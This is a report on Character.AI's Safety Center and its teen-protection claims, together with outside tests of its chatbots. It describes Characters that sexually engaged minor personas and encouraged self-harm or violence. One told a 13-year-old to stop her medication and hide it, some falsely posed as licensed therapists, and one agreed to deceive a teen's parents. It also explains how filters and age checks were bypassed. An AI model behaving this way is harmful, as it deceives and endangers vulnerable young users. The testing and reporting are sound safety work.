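# Character.AI's Safety Center and Its Claims About Protecting Teenagers

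## What the Safety Center says

Character.AI is an online service, launched in 2022, where people talk by text or voice with chatbots called Characters. Character Technologies, a California company, owns and runs it. Each Character has a persona, which its creator sets up by giving it a name, a picture and a description, and it answers in that role. Users write most of the Characters and can keep them private or make them public for others to talk to. A Character may be a likeness of a famous person or a figure from popular fiction, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

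A language model, rather than the Character's author, writes each reply, based on the persona and the conversation so far. The model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. According to Hwb's *Character.AI*, a guide for families from the Welsh government, Characters also remember recent chats and stay in role so that the exchange feels genuine. Of the models in service on 30 September 2025, about 33 percent were the company's own, 52 percent were commercial models that other firms had already adapted, and 15 percent came from open-source communities. Character.AI reported these shares under formal notice, and they appear in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. They count models, not conversations, so a single company-built model could still handle most conversations.

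The terms of service bar anyone under 13, and anyone under 16 who is a citizen or resident of the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' policy documents, recorded the clause in May 2026 as *Age Restrictions (13/16 Minimum)*. It has since withdrawn every clause of the terms that it had published, but guides for parents give the same ages. eSafety gives 13, Hwb gives 16, and Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, gives 13, or 16 in the European Union.

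Both British guides say that sign-up relies on the birth date the user types in. According to Internet Matters, a child who is too young and enters their real birth date sees a notice of a problem, returns to the sign-in page and cannot try again. A child can still get in by entering a false date. Character.AI told eSafety that it introduced age assurance, meaning methods that estimate or verify a user's age, for Australian users in early 2026. It had already announced that from November 2025 under-18s could no longer use open-ended chat, the free back-and-forth conversation with a Character. Teenagers can still hold accounts and use other features, including guided fiction called Stories.

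### The main page and its links

The Safety Center is the public page where Character.AI tells users and parents how it moderates content, protects teenagers and keeps parents informed. Much of its archived wording is headings and links. ConductAtlas' *Teen Safety Commitment Disclosure* preserves a heading from May 2026, "Our commitment to teen safety". ConductAtlas' *User Reporting Mechanism* preserves another, "Reporting". ConductAtlas' *Content Moderation Commitment* includes a line from July that invites readers to learn about the rules that keep the service "safe and welcoming for all" and links to the Community Guidelines.

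What detail the Safety Center offers is mostly on the pages it links to. eSafety's guide lists the main ones. A teen safety page covers the features that make up a separate experience for under-18s, and a content moderation page covers how the company moderates. Another page covers the parental tools, and a mental health page lists sources of support and alternative creative activities for young people.

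Some of the main page's statements cannot be proven false. ConductAtlas' *Safety-by-Design Commitment* preserves a sentence from July 2026 in which the company described a "safety-by-design approach" and a goal of "a safe and engaging experience". A company can sincerely hold that goal whatever happens on its service, so no number of harmful messages would contradict the sentence. The sentence also does not rank safety and engagement, which can conflict. A Character that breaks off a worrying conversation is safer but less engaging.

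A claim in the Community Guidelines is harder to classify. In a clause that ConductAtlas quotes, the company states that under-18s talk to a separate model, built to make them less likely to come across "sensitive or suggestive content". Whether the company runs a separate model for teenagers is checkable, but the promised effect is only comparative. A teen model would satisfy the claim if it produced nine suggestive replies for every ten from the adult model, or if it produced almost none. To measure the difference, somebody would have to send the same messages from teen and adult accounts and count the suggestive replies.

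### Parental Insights, step by step

The main page gives its most concrete detail about Parental Insights, a weekly report to parents that the company launched in March 2025. ConductAtlas' *Teen-Initiated Parental Insights Tool*, a record from July 2026, describes how a teenager sets it up. The teenager opens Preferences, selects the parental insights tab and enters a parent's email address, and can add another parent or guardian in the same way. The parent then receives an invitation. In the text ConductAtlas quotes from its capture of 11 September 2026, the page advises parents to check their spam folder if they cannot find the invitation, and to click Agree.

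From then on, the mother receives a weekly report showing the time her daughter spent on Character.AI and the top Characters she interacted with. The report leaves out the conversations, as THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) noted when the feature was new. The mother might learn that her daughter spent nine hours on the service that week, much of it with a Character called Best Friend, but the name may tell her very little because users choose the names of the Characters they create. The September wording still refers to the Characters a teenager is "interacting with", ten months after free chat ended for her age group. The quoted passages do not explain how the report counts Characters in Stories.

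If the daughter wants to stop sharing, she opens a drop-down menu next to her mother's email address and requests its removal. Her mother then gets an email about the request and has to confirm it. The quoted steps do not cover what happens if her mother never answers. Read literally, they mean the reports continue until she confirms.

The teenager decides whether a parent hears about the account and supplies the parent's email address, which leaves some obvious ways around the feature. The quoted steps include no way for a parent to request the report. This approach is defensible, since a sixteen-year-old may accept a report she agreed to and resent one imposed on her, and leaving out the chats gives her some privacy. But it works best in a family that already talks about the app, because a parent who does not know the child uses it gets no report.

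Character.AI's Help Center describes the same feature differently. The text survives in an undated copy kept by k-ID, a company that supplies other platforms with age checks and parental consent tools.

| Step | Safety Center, September 2026 | Help Center, undated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | The teenager enters a parent's email address | The teenager does the same; an unanswered invitation lapses after 14 days |
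| Acceptance | The parent clicks Agree | The parent follows a link and must prove adulthood |
| What the parent sees | A weekly report with time spent and top Characters | Daily screen time on a dashboard, plus a weekly digest of it |
| Ending | The teenager asks and the parent must confirm | Either side can end it alone; the parent gets a notice if the teenager does |

Under the Help Center's version, the daughter of the mother in Ohio could less easily pass off a friend her own age as a parent, because whoever connects as the parent has to prove they are an adult. The mother can see how many hours her daughter spends on the service but not which Characters she talks to. She cannot set a time limit through the link, and her daughter can remove it without her consent. She can also see screen time from before she connected, because the service records it from the day the account is created.

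The Help Center text is probably newer. The dashboard it describes is Family Connect, which k-ID promoted to makers of consumer AI in *Unlocking AI for Kids and Teens* (2026), a July press release that does not name Character.AI as a customer. Both versions may also be in use, in different countries. If the Help Center's version has replaced the other, the Safety Center was giving parents outdated instructions in September 2026 about whether a teenager can end the reports alone, which may be the point parents care about most.

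### What the main page leaves out

To find out what the moderators remove, readers have to follow the link to the Community Guidelines. In the clauses ConductAtlas quotes from an 11 May 2026 capture, Character.AI bans pornography and nudity, grooming, the promotion or depiction of real-world violence, hateful content about protected groups, body shaming that could promote eating disorders, and attempts to get around its safety systems. It may remove content, issue warnings and suspend accounts, and in serious cases it may ban users permanently or report them to law enforcement. An older ConductAtlas record, *Automated Moderation and Human Review Disclosure*, includes a statement that both software and human reviewers filter content, but the archive no longer lists it among the guidelines' clauses.

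Categories like these do not settle borderline cases. Much of what people do on Character.AI is fiction, and a ban on depicting real-world violence has to draw a line somewhere between a sword fight and a massacre. The quoted clauses do not define that line or give examples of messages that fall just on either side of it.

The archived passages of the main page contain no numbers, neither a failure rate for the filters nor any test results. ConductAtlas' automated commentary on the captures also found no metrics, though an automated reading may not be reliable. The gap matters because a company can truthfully say that it filters harmful content whether its filter works well or poorly. A classifier, an automated filter that labels a message as allowed or not, blocks some harmless messages and lets some harmful ones through. If 10,000 messages in a day break the rules, a filter that catches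 99 percent of them lets 100 through, and one that catches 60 percent lets through 4,000.

The linked pages on moderation and teen safety may include some of these figures. ConductAtlas tracks only four Character.AI documents (the Safety Center's main page, the Community Guidelines, the privacy policy and the terms of service), so it can't be used to check whether the other pages include them.

Character.AI has given more detail to eSafety, which asked how it protected children between July and September 2025. The company counted 37 people responsible for trust and safety at the end of that period: 16 moderators (11 of them contractors), 5 engineers who spent at least half their time on trust and safety, and 16 others. It said it filtered users' messages to all its models and the output of every model that generates text, images or video. It also said that, worldwide in those three months,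 it confirmed 3,164 user reports about pornography as breaches of its terms, along with 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and abuse and 642 about self-harm.

eSafety asked for the error rate of each tool. Character.AI replied that its methods did not translate into such a metric, yet it listed the measurement of precision and recall among those methods. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the filter flags. A company that knows its recall also knows the share of harmful messages it misses, which is the error a parent would ask about. eSafety's summary contains no values for either measure. The regulator did not test the companies' answers, so the staffing and filter figures remain Character.AI's own statements, though an inspector could check them.

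### How far back the record goes

ConductAtlas first captured the main page on 12 May 2026, and its latest successful capture was on 21 October. The quotations in its records are more reliable than the summaries, which a model writes and no person reads before publication. Its change logs can also mislead. ConductAtlas' *Version history* for the terms of service shows that in July 2026 the software logged a corrected typing error in a label and the text of a summer promotion as updates to the terms. The Safety Center's own history is inconsistent. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) says the company removed a footer link about model training on 16 June, but the archive's later record of the page lists no change since monitoring began.

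ConductAtlas has withdrawn some of the clauses it had published from the Safety Center and the Community Guidelines, and all of those from the terms of service. It says it withdrew 13 of the terms clauses because none of the quoted text appears in any capture it holds. The Parental Insights procedure is better supported, because the passage on ending the reports has the same wording in ConductAtlas' *Teen-Controlled Parental Access Revocation*, from May, as in the July and September records. The "safety-by-design" sentence and the teen-safety heading each appear in only one record.

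Neither the page's launch date nor any copy from before May 2026 has been found. Its wording in 2024 and 2025 therefore can't be reconstructed directly, and the company's claims from those years have to be taken from its announcements and from journalists who quoted them.

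## How the company's teen-safety claims changed

Character.AI announced new protections for teenagers five times between October 2024 and October 2025. For most of that year, it tried to keep harmful messages out of conversations that teenagers could otherwise continue as they liked. In the last announcement, it said it was ending those conversations.

### Pop-ups, filters and a separate model

The October 2024 changes came on the day a mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). The company's post about the changes did not mention the death, but TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* noted that the company linked to the post from a message of condolence on X. According to Anderson's (2024) summary in *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with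 New Features for User Protection*, the company presented the changes as one more step in a continuing effort, after six months of investment in trust and safety.

The company said a pop-up now directed users to a suicide prevention hotline when they typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm, but reporters at the news site Futurism rarely saw it in their tests. The company also promised to change its models so that users under 18 would see less suggestive content. All users would see a revised disclaimer that Characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour on the service.

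In November, Character.AI published a roadmap, after Futurism had reported on weaknesses in its moderation. The company had earlier described "changes" to its models for minors, but it now described a separate model with stricter guidelines, according to Wang (2024) in *Character.AI Unveils Future Roadmap*. It also promised to better detect messages that break the rules.

The company delivered the separate model on 12 December, shortly after a second lawsuit. It told Axios that it had developed the model in the previous month to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely (*Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024), a goal also stated in the Community Guidelines. The company also announced classifiers for both users' messages and Characters' replies, and it stopped minors from editing the replies. Editing had been an obvious way around a filter because the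 model continues from the conversation so far. A teenager could rewrite a harmless reply as a suggestive one and get the model to carry on from there.

Parents could not yet see how their children used the app. Jerry Ruoti, the company's head of trust and safety, said that parental controls were still in development, as Gülen (2024) reported in *Character.AI makes long-delayed safety updates after tragic allegations*. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*, however, listed the controls alongside the new model as though both had arrived.

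Parental Insights, a weekly report for parents, followed in March 2025. It showed parents how much time a teenager spent on Character.AI but did not let them limit that time, although TechRadar had described the promised controls as a way to manage it. The company called the feature an "initial step", according to HotHardware's *Character AI Unveils Parental Insights Tool For Parents*. Later that year, the company told eSafety that it offered "parental controls and parental insights", but the regulator's summary does not describe the controls.

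### How the teen model and its classifiers work

Character.AI gave its fullest public description of the under-18 experience to eSafety, covering July to September 2025. The teen model had extra guardrails and "extensive model alignment", meaning further training to shape its replies. Its classifiers filtered a larger share of content on harmful topics, and teenagers could reach fewer Characters. They also received a notice after an hour on the service, as the company had promised the previous October.

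The company said that it had screened the teen model's training data for sexual and self-harm material, and that it used the same data for all but one of its other in-house models. Whatever made the teen model safer than those models therefore had to come from later training and the filters around it.

When a teenager messages a Character, a classifier checks the message for self-harm, sexual content and other material that breaks the rules. The service also compares the message with a list of terms about suicide and self-harm, and directs the teenager to sources of help if any match. The teen model then writes a reply, which another classifier checks. If that classifier blocks the reply, a pop-up warns the teenager to follow the company's rules.

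The check on replies matters because people often express distress without using alarming words. A list of terms could easily miss a user who writes that everyone would be better off without her. If the Character's reply then turned to self-harm, the classifier on a teen account could still direct her to help. On an adult account, according to the company, only a match with the list would do so.

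The company did not explain how it made the teen classifiers stricter. A common method is to lower the score at which a filter blocks a message. For example, a classifier might rate a flirtatious reply as 60 percent likely to break the rules. A filter set at 80 percent would let the reply through, while one set at 50 percent would block it. The lower setting also blocks more harmless messages, such as a scene from a school play in which two characters kiss.

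None of this helps a teenager whom the service mistakes for an adult. In the months eSafety asked about, the company relied on app store ratings, self-declared age or both. A fourteen-year-old who typed an adult's birth date got the adult model and the wider choice of Characters. The company also filtered explicit material for adult users, so she still had some protection, but less than users registered as teenagers.

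Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10 percent of users reported being under 18, in an interview with The Verge reproduced in TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. He said the company had no way to find the "real numbers" until it began using a new age-detection model.

Anand also said that the number of under-18 users fell in 2025 as restrictions came in, because teenagers moved to less safe platforms. Some probably did, but others may have opened new accounts with false birth dates, which stricter rules gave them more reason to do. The company could not distinguish the two groups using self-declared ages, so the number of declared minors could have fallen while just as many minors used the service.

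### The end of open-ended chat

The company kept adjusting its filters into the autumn of 2025. In September the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, co-published a report on harmful conversations between the company's chatbots and test accounts registered to minors. A company spokesperson told Mashable, in an article that CCStartup republished, that the safety team had judged some of the exchanges to be violations but not others. The spokesperson said the team had tried to reproduce the findings and then "refined some of our classifiers".

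On 29 October the company announced a much larger change. It would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their use until then, starting at two hours a day (MLex, 2025). The limit would fall to zero over the following weeks, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. Teenagers could still make videos with Characters, and the company apologised to them for removing the chat.

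The company mostly kept to its timetable in the United States. The phase-out began there on 24 November and then spread to other countries, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Particle's *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided 'Stories' Experience* mentions brief grace periods for some of the heaviest users. The change took longer in Australia, where eSafety dates the end of under-18 chat to early 2026, so some teenagers there may have kept it for weeks or months after the announced deadline.

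Stories launched the same week as the replacement. Teenagers pick two or three Characters and a genre, then choose a premise or let the service generate one. The story stops at set points for them to decide what happens next, and they can replay it with different choices or share the ending with friends. TechRadar's reviewer tried a ready-made story about a vampire princess who works in a magical café. It offered three options at each stop, which he found "a bit restrictive".

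That restriction also makes Stories safer, because a teenager who chooses from three options can't tell a Character about her day or ask whether it loves her. The reviewer suggested that the company might need something between free chat and three fixed options to win teenagers over, and the company told users to expect more formats and creative tools. If those tools let teenagers type their own lines, the company would need a new way to stop a story from turning into a private conversation.

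### How age assurance works

Enforcing a ban on under-18s requires a better age check than a typed birth date. Character.AI combined its own system with tools from Persona, an identity-verification company. Character.AI's system estimates a user's age from signals such as login information and activity on the platform, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Users it classifies as adults don't have to do anything and may never see a prompt.

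If the system predicts that a user is under 18, the company immediately moves the account to the restricted experience, according to an employee's Reddit post reported by PiunikaWeb. A user who disagrees can send Persona a selfie. If the selfie is inconclusive, Persona asks for an identity document, which Character.AI says it never sees.

The age-check process is better at correcting mistakes about adults than about teenagers, because a teenager whom the system takes for an adult keeps access to chat and has no reason to report the error. PiunikaWeb found adults complaining that they had lost access, some of whom had no option to verify their age with an ID. The company told them to contact support.

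Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes on a service this large. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the number of users at 20 million, about 10 percent of them minors. If the system classified 95 percent of each group correctly, it would move 900,000 adults into the teen experience and leave 100,000 teenagers with open-ended chat. Setting it to flag more users as minors would catch more of those teenagers but also ask more adults for selfies.

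The age check was also available only in the United States at first. Users in Brazil, Canada and New Zealand reported on Reddit that they had seen no prompt, and the company confirmed that users outside the United States did not need to do anything yet. In places where the ban took effect before the age check, teenagers could still get around the ban by giving a false birth date.

### A different account of the harm

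The company's reasoning changed along with its rules. In 2024 it mostly described the danger as teenagers seeing sexual or violent content, which it said a better model and better filters would make less likely. In October 2025 it wrote that news reports and regulators had raised questions about content and about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", as quoted by SiliconANGLE.

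A thirteen-year-old might talk to the same Character for four hours every night about school, her parents and how lonely she is, and the Character might always be kind. Every message might pass the filters, which would then have succeeded by the 2024 standard. But if the harm comes from how long she spends talking to the Character, or from her preferring it to her friends, the filters would miss it however they were set.

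The hourly notice and the reminder that Characters are not real people, both from October 2024, show that the company had already considered that time spent chatting and attachment to Characters could be a problem. But those measures left teenagers to decide whether to keep chatting. By removing the chat, the company treated the format itself as a risk, which means that the teen model it had offered for almost a year was not a complete solution.

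The company attributed the concern to reporters and regulators and did not say that it had found such harm. Futurism noted that the post mentioned no lawsuits and cited no safety research by the company. According to BusinessGhana, Anand argued that an AI acting as a friend was risky for children and did not fit the company's plan to become a role-play platform. But he also told Wired, as quoted by Futurism, that Characters were "very rarely" a true replacement for a person, because the app made clear that they were entertainment. If the disclaimer works that well, the need for a teen ban is less clear.

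*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company called its steps "extraordinary" and more "conservative" than those of its peers, and that it wanted to set a precedent. The claim has some merit, because Anand acknowledged to The Verge that users spent far less time on the remaining features than on chat, so the company was taking its main product away from up to a tenth of its declared users. It was also under pressure from several lawsuits and from politicians, so the decision looks less voluntary, though it was just as strict.

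*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the age limit, while others questioned how the company would check ages. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that co-filed the first lawsuits against the company, objected that the incentives behind the product's design remain. In a separate statement, the group called an adults-only service "a simple first step" and said that nobody should face a product built mainly to collect and profit from user data.

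If, as the company's argument implies, free conversation with a Character can harm a seventeen-year-old even when every filter works, it can probably still harm her when she turns eighteen. The company could reply that adults are entitled to take risks that society protects children from, such as drinking alcohol. That would justify an age limit, but it would not justify designing the chat to be as hard as possible to leave. The 2025 announcement did not settle how the company should treat lonely young adults.

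Some users who described themselves as minors were sad or angry, and Futurism found them blaming parents, the developers and one another. "I very much blame my own fellow teenagers over anything," one wrote. Another thought that most users were probably under 18, a far larger share than the company reported. Such comments can't establish the true number, but they show that some users had little trust in the declared ages.

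### What changed in 2026

The only edit to the Safety Center on record for 2026 came in June, when Character.AI removed the model-training link. ConductAtlas rated the change as minor, but Character.AI had told eSafety that it fine-tuned its models on people's past conversations, so a parent might well want to know what happens to a teenager's chats. The information may still exist elsewhere, since eSafety describes the Safety Center as covering how the company trains its language models.

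The Parental Insights instructions were still on the page in September, a year and a half after the company called the feature an initial step.

It is unclear whether the AI Safety Lab that Character.AI promised ever opened. In October 2025 the company said it would establish and fund the lab as an independent nonprofit to develop new safety techniques for AI entertainment and share what it learned, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy to sell itself under court supervision. Its announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), says that a "safe and engaging experience" remains a top priority but does not mention the lab. A bankruptcy notice might omit the lab in any case, but a lab that depended on Character.AI's money would have needed another source of funding or a buyer willing to keep the promise.

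## What testers and reporters found on the platform

Reporters, advocacy groups and researchers began testing these safeguards in late 2024, mostly by opening accounts and talking to Characters. The birth date a tester entered at sign-up largely determines which of the company's claims the test checks. From December 2024, an account registered to a fourteen-year-old ran on the teen model, so a sexual reply meant that model or its filters had failed. If the tester gave a false adult birth date, the account ran on the adult model, and a sexual reply shows what a teenager could reach by lying about her age.

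### Moderation of Characters

Soon after the first lawsuit, in October 2024, Futurism's reporters found many Characters devoted to suicide, though the profiles often advertised skill in preventing it (Dupré, 2026, *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*). One discouraged the reporters from calling a real hotline. They also told the company about Characters written as sexual predators, one of which stayed online with more than 80,000 logged conversations, according to Dupré's *Character.AI Promises Changes After Revelations of Pedophile and Suicide Bots*.

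In December 2024 Futurism found dozens of Characters modelled on real mass killers, and others that simulated school shootings or impersonated the victims. The company did not answer the reporters, but it deleted the examples listed in their email. When Futurism looked again in March 2026, it found Characters based on several of the same killers, and one account hosted 24 Characters of this kind. The company did not immediately comment.

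The reporters found these Characters with simple keyword searches, which makes the lapse hard to excuse. A spokesperson had told Fortune (2025) that the company moderated Characters proactively and used blocklists, including its own, which it regularly expanded. A blocklist is a list of forbidden terms that software can check against text such as a new Character's name, and a notorious killer's full name is among the easiest terms to include. Many of these Characters carried their subjects' real names and photographs, which made them easier to moderate than borderline fiction.

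Several times the company removed Characters only after a reporter asked about them. In 2024 it took down simulations of a school shooting and imitations of sex offenders after Gazetteer SF inquired and published a story, according to the outlet's *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators*. A spokesperson said then, too, that the company moderates "both proactively and in response to user reports". The BBC found imitations of two dead British teenagers the same year, and Fortune later found imitations of the boy whose death led to the first lawsuit.

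In October 2025 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, published *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*, about a Character modelled on the sex offender. The Bureau's reporter also tested a "doctor" and a "therapist" that implied they were human. Some Characters claimed medical qualifications, and one suggested meeting in person. The company's disclaimer that Characters are not real people appears in the same chat window, so a user who trusts the Character has to disbelieve the disclaimer. A week after the article appeared, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and the Bureau counted the decision as a result of its work.

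A small experiment suggests why such Characters keep returning. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the American family advocacy group ParentsTogether Action, researchers created and published a Character. Other users could talk to it immediately, and the researchers saw no sign of a safety review. An automated check may have run instantly, or a moderator may have looked later, but no person approved the Character before the public could use it.

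Character.AI looks better when compared with its competitors. For *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026) split 5,000 deliberately difficult questions among 100 popular Characters on each of 16 platforms, 50 per Character, then repeated the test with 100 randomly chosen Characters. Software judged the answers. On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 percent of questions. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of unsafe answers among the 16 platforms, but it still did worse than all ten general-purpose models in the study, none of which reached 25 percent.

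The test did not cover teenagers' accounts, and it probably overstates the harm to adults who want fiction. A villain who stays in character when answering a question about crime may count as unsafe, even if the user asked for a villain. Wei and colleagues write that a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth.

### Accounts registered to teenagers

In April 2025, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media for families, published the first detailed outside assessment of the teen experience. It worked with psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm lab and used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) reports that the service refused many prompts from teen accounts, but that testers still obtained sexual role-play, encouragement to drop out of school, and hostile or manipulative replies. Darja Djordjevic of Stanford told The Markup (2025)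 that she was surprised by how quickly conversations became sexually explicit.

Voice mode was the weakest point. Some testers who switched to it had conversations that seemed to have none of the teen guardrails. In one, a Character engaged sexually with a tester who was posing as a 14-year-old and had stated that age. The service saved these conversations as text in the chat window, so the company's text classifiers could have checked each reply. The gap therefore looks more like an oversight than a technical limit.

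ParentsTogether Action ran a larger test with the Heat Initiative and published it in September 2025, about nine months after the company announced the teen model. Adult researchers invented five children aged 12 to 15 and opened an account for each. Four accounts gave the child's age. The fifth child was 12, below the minimum age, so the researchers registered her as 13 and told each Character that she was 12. They chose ten Characters per child, each with at least 5,000 previous interactions, and talked to each for 15 minutes. They talked for another 30 to 60 minutes with the 26 that introduced new ideas and asked questions.

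In about 50 hours, the researchers logged 669 harmful replies, or one roughly every four and a half minutes.

| Category | Harmful replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, harm to self and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The total can mislead because ParentsTogether Action counted each reply separately, so a Character that flirted for forty replies would add forty. The grooming category also ranges from simulated sexual acts to excessive praise, and a stricter reader would exclude some of the milder entries. But the worst cases are serious however the replies are counted. One Character advised a 13-year-old with depression to stop taking her prescribed medication and to hide this from her parents. The group published full transcripts, so readers can check its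 judgements.

The filters worked some of the time. They blocked certain slurs in Characters' messages to these accounts but missed others. A homework Character declined to buy alcohol for a 14-year-old, but in the same conversation it agreed to pose as a school friend in its messages so that his parents would not worry.

While Character.AI was facing its first two lawsuits, Dupré reported that it appeared to have blocked minors from some of its most popular Characters based on real people and well-known fiction. Yet in 2025 the ParentsTogether accounts, all registered to minors, could chat with Characters based on a Star Wars heroine, a football star and several other celebrities. Either the restriction covered only some Characters, or the company had relaxed it, or users had uploaded new copies.

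The company adjusted its classifiers after the report. It also told the Washington Post that users had created the Characters imitating the actor Timothée Chalamet and the singer Chappell Roan, and that it had removed both. This response addresses the complaint about those two Characters but doesn't explain why the teen model and its classifiers let the replies through, since the company's model generates the replies no matter who designs the Character.

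In a test published in March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-old boys planning violence and collected more than 700 responses from ten chatbots, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Character.AI's Characters helped with requests about targets and weapons 83.3 percent of the time. They encouraged violence in seven cases, or about one in ten of their responses if the testers divided the total evenly among the chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that only Anthropic's Claude reliably discouraged the supposed attackers.

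The personas were supposed to live in the United States and Ireland. A 13-year-old in Ireland was too young to sign up with their real birth date, and one in the United States could have chatted only before the ban took full effect. The result is therefore strong evidence about the Characters but weak evidence about the teen model.

### The crisis pop-up

The pop-up that refers users to a suicide hotline improved after 2024. That year, Futurism's reporters rarely saw it, even when they stated an urgent intent to die. By April 2025, obvious references to self-harm generally brought up hotline information or another suitable response in Common Sense Media's tests. When a 13-year-old persona plainly described self-harm in ParentsTogether's test, the service blocked the message and offered a helpline.

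Indirect language remained a problem. The Character replied approvingly when the same persona referred to self-harm in slang. After a Common Sense tester described hearing voices, not eating and other signs of mania, the Character stopped expressing concern and welcomed the tester's plan to go camping away from other people. A 2026 review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, similarly reports that chatbots have become better at answering explicit statements, but some still miss veiled ones.

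In December 2025 the American television programme 60 Minutes tested Character.AI's pop-up using an account with a false adult age. When the reporters wrote that they wanted to die, a link to mental health resources appeared. They could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked while expressing distress, according to CBS News' *A mom thought her daughter was texting friends before her suicide* (2025).

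The company had promised to direct users to help, and in this case it did. It is less clear whether it should also have stopped the conversation, because ending a chat can leave a suicidal person with nobody to turn to. ParentsTogether Action wanted the company to connect such users to professionals immediately and warned against removing them from the platform without support.

If the conversation continues, the Character's replies matter more than the link. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a study by Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, evaluated those replies in mid-2026. A language model played six people in suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl, and held 360 conversations of 20 turns each with three Character.AI Characters: a therapist, a bully and a best friend. Another model checked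 each reply for harmful behaviour, such as playing down the danger or encouraging the suicide plan.

The therapist persona produced at least five instances of harmful behaviour in 92.5 percent of its conversations. The best friend was little safer than the bully, at 85 percent against 86.7 percent. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, was 10 percent. Once the user had a definite plan, the best friend averaged 21.2 instances per conversation, compared with 17.9 for the therapist.

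The Characters also recognised risk less often as it became more explicit. They fully recognised it in 62 to 88 percent of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 17 to 28 percent of those about a definite plan. Liao and colleagues caution that the judging model may react more strongly to explicit material, which could explain the drop. They scored the chatbots' turns, so a pop-up outside the conversation may not have counted in the company's favour.

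By then the company had ended open-ended chat for minors, so these conversations presumably took place on accounts that the service treated as adult. They show what a teenager would encounter after getting past the age check, but provide no evidence about the teen model.

Many companion apps give users weak support in a crisis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots on three simulated adolescent emergencies. Companion chatbots referred the user to specific help in 11 percent of conversations, compared with 73 percent for general assistants. The study gives no separate result for Character.AI.

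### Parental Insights and the age check

Teenagers have to opt in to Parental Insights. When ParentsTogether's researchers set up their accounts, the sign-up process did not offer the feature, and a child had to find it in the settings. Nobody appears to have tested whether its weekly reports are accurate or whether parents act on them.

Parents who already supervise a child's phone can still miss the app. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that one mother and her former husband regularly checked their daughter's phone use and text messages but were unfamiliar with AI platforms. The parents in the 60 Minutes report said they had monitored their 13-year-old carefully and had never heard of Character.AI. Their daughter died in 2023, before Parental Insights existed.

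Until late 2025, Character.AI barely checked users' ages. ParentsTogether's researchers found that August that neither teen nor adult accounts required verification. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026), a study of young users, also describes signing up with a false age as easy.

Andrew Clark, a psychiatrist at Boston University, tested two therapist Characters for *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (2025). He affirmed that he was at least 18 when he set up his account, then told the Characters that he was 14, 15 or 16. Both continued despite the contradiction and presented themselves as licensed therapists. When he asked each to endorse six harmful or unwise plans, such as dating a teacher, one endorsed one plan and the other endorsed three. ChatGPT and Gemini each endorsed one, so the first Character did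 no worse on this test than the general assistants.

The main evidence on the system that replaced self-declared age is a 60 Minutes test from December 2025, after the ban had taken effect in the United States. The reporters found it easy to lie about their age and reach the adult version. The company declined an interview and said in a statement that "we have always prioritized safety for all users".

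The test was difficult for the new system, which estimates age partly from activity, because new accounts have little activity to analyse. The reporters were also adults, so software that estimated their age from their behaviour would have correctly let them in. A better test, which no one has published, would follow accounts used by real teenagers for several weeks and record how many the system moved to the restricted experience, and when.

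The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported in June that banned users looked for services with fewer restrictions as the larger ones became stricter. Dozens of small, home-made chatbot sites had appeared, and the developer of one admitted that he still needed to encrypt the sensitive messages people sent through it. The age check may therefore protect teenagers who give up chatting but expose some of the others to worse services.

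There is little evidence about what self-declared teenagers can still see, and nobody appears to have published a test of Stories. In March 2026, Barrientos reported in *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* that under-18 accounts could open descriptions of Epstein-themed scenes and generate images from them, and that the company had not replied to inquiries. The article, published on a gadget review site, gave little detail about how the accounts were tested. If the article is right, teenagers' accounts could still reach harmful user-made material after chat was removed.

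### The limits of these tests

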